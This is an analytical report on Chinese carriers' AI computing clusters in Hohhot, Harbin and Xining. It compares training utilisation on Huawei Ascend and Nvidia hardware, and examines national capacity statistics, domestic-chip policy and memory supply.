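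Some problems have little effect until a cluster is large. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes training a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. The CPUs in each server, which send work to the accelerators, were also running monitoring and other background tasks. Reserving some of them for training raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 cards but by 5–10% on 8,192, because at that size one late server delays many more cards. A good result on a few hundred cards is therefore weak evidence of how well a site like Harbin performs.

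Huawei's own results are better. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports an MFU of more than 52% for a dense model of 135 billion parameters trained on 8,192 Ascend cards. Huawei used the same eight-stage pipeline as China Telecom but put six blocks of layers on each card, which cut idle time from 30% to 7% and raised the MFU to about 43%. Most of the remaining gain came from merging operations, so that the cards moved less data and communicated while they calculated. With as little idle time, TeleChat2 would have had an MFU of about 41% instead of 34.1%, close to the 43% Huawei reached before its further changes. Most of the gap between the two companies may therefore come from software and tuning.

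Utilisation also depends heavily on the model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the same team, reports 30.0% when training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 cards, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before optimisation. Such models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, often on other cards, so they communicate more per unit of arithmetic.

Huawei also reports that the run processed 1.46 million tokens per second, which allows a check of the 30% MFU. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 39 billion active parameters, so the usual formula gives 342 PFLOPS for the cluster, or 57 TFLOPS per card. That is 15% of a 374-TFLOPS peak and 19% of a 300-TFLOPS one. The rest of the reported 30% must come from arithmetic that the formula leaves out, mainly in attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), or from a lower assumed peak.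 Huawei's figure may be right, but it is not comparable with an MFU calculated from the simple formula.

### Achieved arithmetic on each side

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is a percentage of a chip's own peak, so comparing Ascend and Nvidia clusters requires multiplying MFU by the peak per card and the number of cards. For TeleChat2, 6,144 cards × 0.374 PFLOPS per card × 34.1% MFU is about 780 PFLOPS of useful arithmetic.

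Wan and colleagues don't give the MFU of Meta's run, but it can be estimated. Huawei says training Pangu Ultra took about 29% as many operations as training Llama 3. Pangu Ultra took 6 × 135 billion parameters × 13.2 trillion tokens, or 1.07 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 3.7 × 10^25 for Llama 3. At full speed, 16,384 H100s would perform 7.6 × 10^25 operations in the 54 days that Wan and colleagues give for the run. The MFU would be 49% if those 54 days covered all the training, and lower if they covered only part of it. A more cautious MFU of 40%, which corresponds to 66 days of training, gives a throughput of 16,384 × 0.989 PFLOPS × 40%, or about 6,500 PFLOPS.

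| Run | Peak per card, TFLOPS | MFU | Achieved per card, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2, Ascend | 374 (assumed) | 34.1% | 128 |
| Pangu Ultra, Ascend | 374 (assumed) | 52% | 194 |
| Llama 3, H100 | 989 | 40% (estimate) | 396 |
| Beam, B300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

On these figures, an H100 in Meta's cluster did about twice as much useful arithmetic as a card in Huawei's best run and three times as much as one in China Telecom's. The advantage doesn't depend much on the estimate for Llama 3, because an H100 needs an MFU of only 20% to match an Ascend card at 52%.

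In the last row, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady MFU of 21% on Nvidia's B300, well below both Ascend runs, yet each GPU did more than twice as much useful arithmetic as each Huawei card. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, also reports low MFU on Nvidia hardware, with medians of 19–21% on H100s.

If Harbin ran one job on all its cards at 34% to 52% MFU, it would achieve 2,300 to 3,600 PFLOPS, about as much as 5,900 to 9,100 H100s at 40% MFU. The estimate of 7,000 H100-equivalents based on its peak performance falls within that range. But China Mobile hasn't shown that Harbin reaches such utilisation, and limits on batch size would make that harder. Wang and colleagues say engineers usually keep early training steps between 4 and 8 million tokens, because larger batches can harm the finished model. With TeleChat2's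 layout, 18,432 cards would form 288 pipelines. Even a step of 9 million tokens would give each pipeline only four sequences, half as many as at 6,144 cards, so the cards would spend more time idle.

The reports also calculate MFU differently, which further limits the comparison. The Beam report leaves out the core attention arithmetic, which made up about 2% of the total in its pretraining. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software, includes this arithmetic, which accounts for 26.5% of the total in a small model on Ascend cards. Leaving it out would lower that model's MFU by about a quarter. MFU also depends on which part of training a team measures. Beam's 21% falls to 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. At ByteDance, code improvements during the mixture-of-experts run raised its MFU by 58%, so one run can produce very different figures. Wan and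 colleagues publish only these relative changes, not the absolute MFU.

Running the same program on both kinds of chip avoids most of these problems, but public tests of this kind are small. In one, reported in *Deploying Atmospheric and Oceanic AI Models on Chinese Hardware and Framework* (2025), the Ascend 910B came within 5% of the A100's training time on an ocean model. The A100 dates from 2020 and has a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOPS, less than the 910B's probable peak. The test suggests that the 910B performs roughly like an A100 on some workloads, but it doesn't show how well thousands of cards work together.

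### The chip table shown at Xining

The public evidence for China Unicom's site is a table of specifications shown in a CCTV report. It compares domestic cards with Nvidia's H20 and the older A800, a version of the A100 with slower links for the Chinese market. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) relays the table's contents from EE Times China.

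| Card | Memory | Link speed between cards |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head PPU | 96 GB (HBM2e) | 700 GB/s |
| Nvidia A800 | 80 GB | 400 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB (HBM3, a newer type) | somewhat above 700 GB/s |

These are design values, not measurements from training jobs at Xining, and they omit the arithmetic rate. TrendForce reports that 16,384 of the site's T-Head cards have a combined peak of 1,945 PFLOPS, or 119 TFLOPS each. Nvidia's 16-bit peaks are 312 TFLOPS for the A800 and 148 for the H20. If the Xining total is also a 16-bit figure, the PPU has well under half the A800's arithmetic rate, although it beats the A800 on memory and links. It is fairer to describe the PPU as matching the H20.

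TrendForce lists Huawei's 910B among the chips deployed at Xining, but Reuters doesn't name Huawei as a supplier. The 910B may have been in the chart only for comparison.

### Software

The teams that reported good results on Ascend chips had close help from Huawei, the manufacturer. The TeleChat3-MoE report has many Huawei employees as co-authors, and Wang and colleagues thank Huawei engineers for their support on TeleChat2. A university or company renting a few servers in Hohhot may not get the same help.

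Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes problems such a user can encounter. Yu ran inference, the use of finished models, on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 cards. The machine hosted two services based on DeepSeek models, one to grade other models' answers and one to answer questions about images. Before both services worked, the software that connects the cards to a popular inference program needed twelve changes to its source code. Yu also had to switch off several features that increase speed because they caused errors or were unstable. One fault silently corrupted the model's output when its layers were split between two groups of cards. Under sustained load, the cards sometimes crashed with codes that gave little clue to the cause, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.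 Throughput on the grading service peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell as more were added.

Both services eventually ran correctly, and Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that engineering effort is the main burden of using it. The study covers only one machine and one line of software versions, its models use some of the least-tested features, and Yu didn't run the same services on Nvidia cards under controlled conditions. The faults it found can't be assumed to affect training in the same way, because training uses different software on top of CANN.

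Difficulty diagnosing faults is a recurring complaint at cluster scale. Wang and colleagues write that error codes were hard to interpret and that engineers struggled to find the server where a fault had started. ByteDance has related trouble with Nvidia hardware. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the cases in which a GPU silently produced wrong results. ByteDance responded by removing the whole group of suspect servers and restarting with spares, without waiting to find the faulty one. A carrier could do the same with Ascend cards if it keeps enough spare servers ready.

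## What statistics, policy documents and outside estimates show about the clusters' role

The policy behind the carriers' clusters began as a programme for siting data centres. Under "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), the government steers data centres towards eight hub regions, partly because most demand for computing is in the east while much of the renewable electricity is in the west. Hohhot belongs to the Inner Mongolia hub. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) reports that more than 60% of that hub's computing capacity serves Beijing. Harbin and Xining lie outside all eight hubs.

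The government's 2023 action plan for computing infrastructure called for coordinated construction of high-performance AI centres. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, says policy has since shifted from encouraging construction to planning where capacity should go. The ministry's five-year plan for the sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for clusters of 10,000 cards, 100,000 cards and more, and for greater efforts to adapt computing sites to domestic chips. It aims to raise national AI computing capacity from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030, which is growth of 44% a year.

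The planned investment looks small for that target. The ministry expects carriers and large internet companies to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure over the five years, compared with 3.7 trillion in the previous five. China Mobile's large server order in spring 2024 cost about 800,000 yuan per PFLOPS, assuming its cards match those in Harbin. At that price, adding 8,210 EFLOPS would cost 6.6 trillion yuan. To meet the target, either computing will have to become much cheaper or companies outside the ministry's count will have to build much of the new capacity.

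### Rules on domestic chips

The five-year plan sets no minimum share for domestic chips. Stricter requirements appear only in press reports citing unnamed sources. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today in November, describes guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources didn't name the agency responsible, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide. The government doesn't seem to have published the guidance.

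The clusters in Hohhot, Harbin and Xining had all opened by then, so the guidance can't explain their original choice of chips. It could affect their expansions, though Reuters doesn't say whether a state-owned carrier's own money counts as state funding.

A larger plan was in draft by June 2026. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, wanted to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it, and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips. The plan would therefore allow some Nvidia hardware, unlike the guidance Reuters described.

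### The clusters' share of national capacity

| Date | AI computing capacity, EFLOPS | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Industry ministry's five-year plan |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | National computing conference |
| End of July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration |

The two June figures almost certainly belong to the same series, because the annual growth of 177% reported in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) matches the rise from 788 to 2,185. Gu, in People's Daily, attributes the 788 figure to the ministry, and CAICT identifies it as an FP16 figure.

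The July figure comes from a different agency, and Li and Yuan don't give its precision or method. It is 12% higher than June's, whereas a month of growth at the previous year's pace would have added 9%. The two agencies may well count in much the same way, but these growth rates aren't close enough to prove it.

The rise in the second half of 2025 is harder to believe. Capacity supposedly doubled in those six months, then grew by 37% in the next six. The 802 EFLOPS added in the second half of 2025 would require about 2.1 million cards like Harbin's, or a million of the faster Ascend 910C. CAICT, citing the market research firm IDC, puts all accelerator sales in China in 2024 at just over 2.7 million cards. Some of the increase may therefore come from a more complete count, since the ministry has been setting up nationwide monitoring of computing capacity.

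Figures for the hubs are even less comparable over time. CAICT's numbers imply that the eight hubs had about 174 EFLOPS of AI computing in early 2025. By July 2026 they had more than 80% of the 2,450 EFLOPS total, or over 1,960 EFLOPS. If both figures were right and covered the same places, capacity outside the hubs would have fallen from roughly 600 EFLOPS to less than 500 during a building boom. The later figure probably covers a wider area.

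None of this changes the order of magnitude of the carriers' share of computing capacity. Hohhot's original 6.7 EFLOPS is 0.27% of the July 2026 national total and about 2% of the 326 EFLOPS reported for Inner Mongolia. Adding Harbin and Xining brings the national share to 0.7%. The clusters' share was larger when they were new, but even in June 2025 Hohhot and Harbin together supplied only 1.7% of national capacity.

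Huawei's own campus in Hohhot's Horinger district is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, as two more buildings came into use. Its researchers use satellite images to judge when a building's cooling towers are running, estimate the building's power from its cooling equipment, and work out how many Ascend chips that power could support. They can't see how many cards are inside, so the estimate could be too high if a building is half-empty.

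Epoch AI also compares chips at 8-bit precision. If Ascend chips gain as much speed as the H100 does when going from 16 bits to 8, the ratio stays the same and the campus has about 80 EFLOPS at FP16. That is more than 70% of the capacity China Mobile reports for the whole country, including rented machines. An estimate of computing on domestic chips based on carrier sites would miss most of it.

### China Mobile's changing count

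| Date | EFLOPS | What China Mobile counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 29.2 | Its own capacity, FP16 |
| April 2025 | over 43 | Not stated |
| End of 2025 | 92.5 | Own and rented, FP16 |
| End of June 2026 | 112.7 | Own and rented, FP16 |
| July 2026 | over 107 | Not stated |

China Mobile's reported capacity almost quadrupled in 18 months, partly because the company began counting leased capacity. The 29.2 EFLOPS in its *中国移动有限公司 2024 年可持续发展报告* excludes leased capacity, according to MLex. The 92.5 EFLOPS in its *2025 Annual Results* and the 112.7 EFLOPS in its *Interim Report 2026* include it, according to footnotes in both documents.

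The company had planned to reach just over 34 EFLOPS of its own by the end of 2025. Huanqiu reported that Yang Jie, then chairman, had already claimed more than 43 EFLOPS in April 2025, so that figure probably included rented machines too. If China Mobile only just met its plan, nearly two-thirds of the 92.5 EFLOPS was rented. The "over 107" comes from a July speech by Zhang Dong, a deputy general manager, relayed in The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Zhang's figure is lower than the one for the end of June, presumably because he was using an older total.

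China Mobile may not have met its 2028 computing goal two years early. Huanqiu's *中国移动发布“AI+”行动计划升级暨“AI+”生态联盟* (2025) gives the goal as more than 100 EFLOPS of entirely domestic computing, while the later totals cover chips of any origin. China Mobile doesn't publish the domestic share. The goal also doesn't specify the numerical precision or whether rented domestic capacity counts.

China Mobile has undertaken only to "explore" a 100,000-card cluster, according to Huanqiu and China Daily, though MLex writes that the company will build one. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910C cards would peak at 78 EFLOPS at FP16, so the two aims overlap heavily.

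CAICT describes China Unicom's strategy as one very large centre, several hubs for both training and running models, and local sites for running them. Xining's 3.6 EFLOPS is small beside China Mobile's total. Even the 20 EFLOPS planned for the finished site would be only 0.8% of national capacity in July 2026.

### The carriers as early buyers

One argument for the clusters is that chip makers need customers to improve new chips that aren't yet good enough to attract them. Free Malaysia Today notes that Chinese chip makers have struggled to sell to developers who are used to Nvidia's software. Carriers buy thousands of cards anyway, and China Telecom's fixes to its Ascend clusters show how much the chips can improve when used at that scale.

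The carriers were an important early market for domestic AI cards, but far from the only one. At eight cards per server, China Mobile's two tenders in early 2024 and China Unicom's that April come to about 94,000 cards. CAICT, again citing IDC, reports that Chinese makers shipped more than 820,000 cards in 2024 and doubled their market share in a year, from 15% to 30%. If all the carriers' cards were domestic and arrived that year, they made up about 11% of Chinese makers' shipments, and a larger share of Huawei's alone.

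According to CAICT, China Mobile has also used a domestic cluster of the ten-thousand-card class to train a Jiutian model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and has adapted the model to several makes of chip. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, over two and a half times as many as China Telecom's TeleChat2. The whole Harbin cluster would need about 89 days to do the same training at TeleChat2's utilisation. CAICT does not give the number of cards or the duration, so the run is better evidence that the chips can finish a large job than of how efficiently they do it.

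Chen Yangfan, China Mobile's general manager, told the September 2026 computing conference that the company would also invest in AI and chip companies, China Daily reports. A carrier that owns part of its chip supplier has more reason to help fix bad chips, but also to keep buying them.

### Idle and scattered capacity

The opposite worry is that state companies build capacity because policy rewards building. CAICT finds at the start of its report that usage varies widely between AI centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned investment platforms most need to improve. It describes Hohhot and Harbin as operating efficiently, but it gives no utilisation rate for either, and it answers to the ministry that promotes such clusters.

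China Mobile reports that utilisation of its "in-service resources" was above 90% in mid-2026. The figure covers the whole company and comes without a definition. A card that a customer has reserved might count as used while idle, and a card still waiting for its first customer might not count as in service. The rate also does not measure model FLOPs utilisation, since a card can be busy all day and achieve only a third of its peak.

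China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services in the first half of 2026, up 130% on a year earlier. That is about 103,000 yuan a year per PFLOPS of its average capacity in those months. At that rate, servers bought at the spring 2024 price would take nearly eight years to earn back their cost, not counting electricity and staff. The company trains its own models on some of this capacity and reports its AI services separately, so low revenue doesn't prove that cards stand idle. But it suggests that paying customers alone don't yet bring in enough to justify the hardware.

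There is little evidence about particular users. China Daily reported that China Mobile's cloud business began offering every version of DeepSeek's models from Hohhot in February 2025, and that two other computing centres in the same district did the same. DeepSeek's largest model at the time had 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each fit in the memory of eleven 64-gigabyte cards. Heavy traffic would require many copies of the model, but the announcement included no usage figures. The site's other known uses, such as the oil-well model, are small.

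CAICT's own account of demand supports this. It estimates that 90% of training work consists of adapting existing models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer, for which a centre of about 100 PFLOPS is enough. Only training a large general model from scratch needs a ten-thousand-card cluster. Few organisations in China train such models, and those that do, such as Alibaba and Baidu, have their own clusters.

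Capacity spread over many sites is harder to use, and the government has a separate programme to address this. *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) aims to connect public computing resources nationwide through common standards by 2028, so that a customer can find and rent spare capacity elsewhere. This would help with small jobs and running finished models, but it wouldn't by itself turn several small centres into one large training cluster, because cards exchange data constantly during training.

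Carriers have tried to get around that limit. According to CAICT, China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95% of the performance of a single cluster, and China Mobile kept more than 98% in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model. Such results are plausible if engineers keep the most frequent exchanges inside each site and send only the averaged corrections over the long link. But CAICT doesn't say how many cards the tests used, and results from a few hundred cards would reveal little about a cluster of ten thousand.

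### Memory supply

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside an accelerator's processor, may limit expansion more than money does. Parameter, a technology site, writes that China stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before US restrictions, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C packages. It expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to add about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 packages. Parameter names no source for these numbers, so they are weak evidence, though they are consistent with each other at about eight stacks per package.

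On those figures, China Mobile could get enough memory to reach 100 EFLOPS. Doing so with only new 910C cards would take about 128,000 packages and a million stacks, half of CXMT's expected output for one year. But if domestic chips supplied 80% of the growth from mid-2026 to the national target of 9,800 EFLOPS, and each needed as much memory per unit of arithmetic as the 910C, they would use about 62 million stacks, nearly five times the reported stockpile. To meet that target, China would need far more domestic HBM, chips that do more arithmetic per stack, or more foreign accelerators than the draft network plan would allow.

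### Towards 100,000 cards

Carriers have kept building despite these doubts. In April 2026, China Telecom and Alibaba opened a cluster in Shaoguan, Guangdong, with 10,000 Zhenwu chips designed by Alibaba's T-Head. Quartz reports that the partners expect it to grow to 100,000 chips. Alibaba has its own models and cloud customers to use the chips, which lowers the risk that they sit idle. China Telecom also runs a Huawei Ascend supernode centre in Shaoguan, so the city already has two kinds of domestic chip with separate software.

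Sugon, the computer maker behind the 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou, reached that size well before China Mobile's 2028 date. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that more than 20 applications have run on the full system. Its examples are mostly scientific simulations, in fields such as weather and materials, and the article doesn't mention a large language model trained on all the cards.
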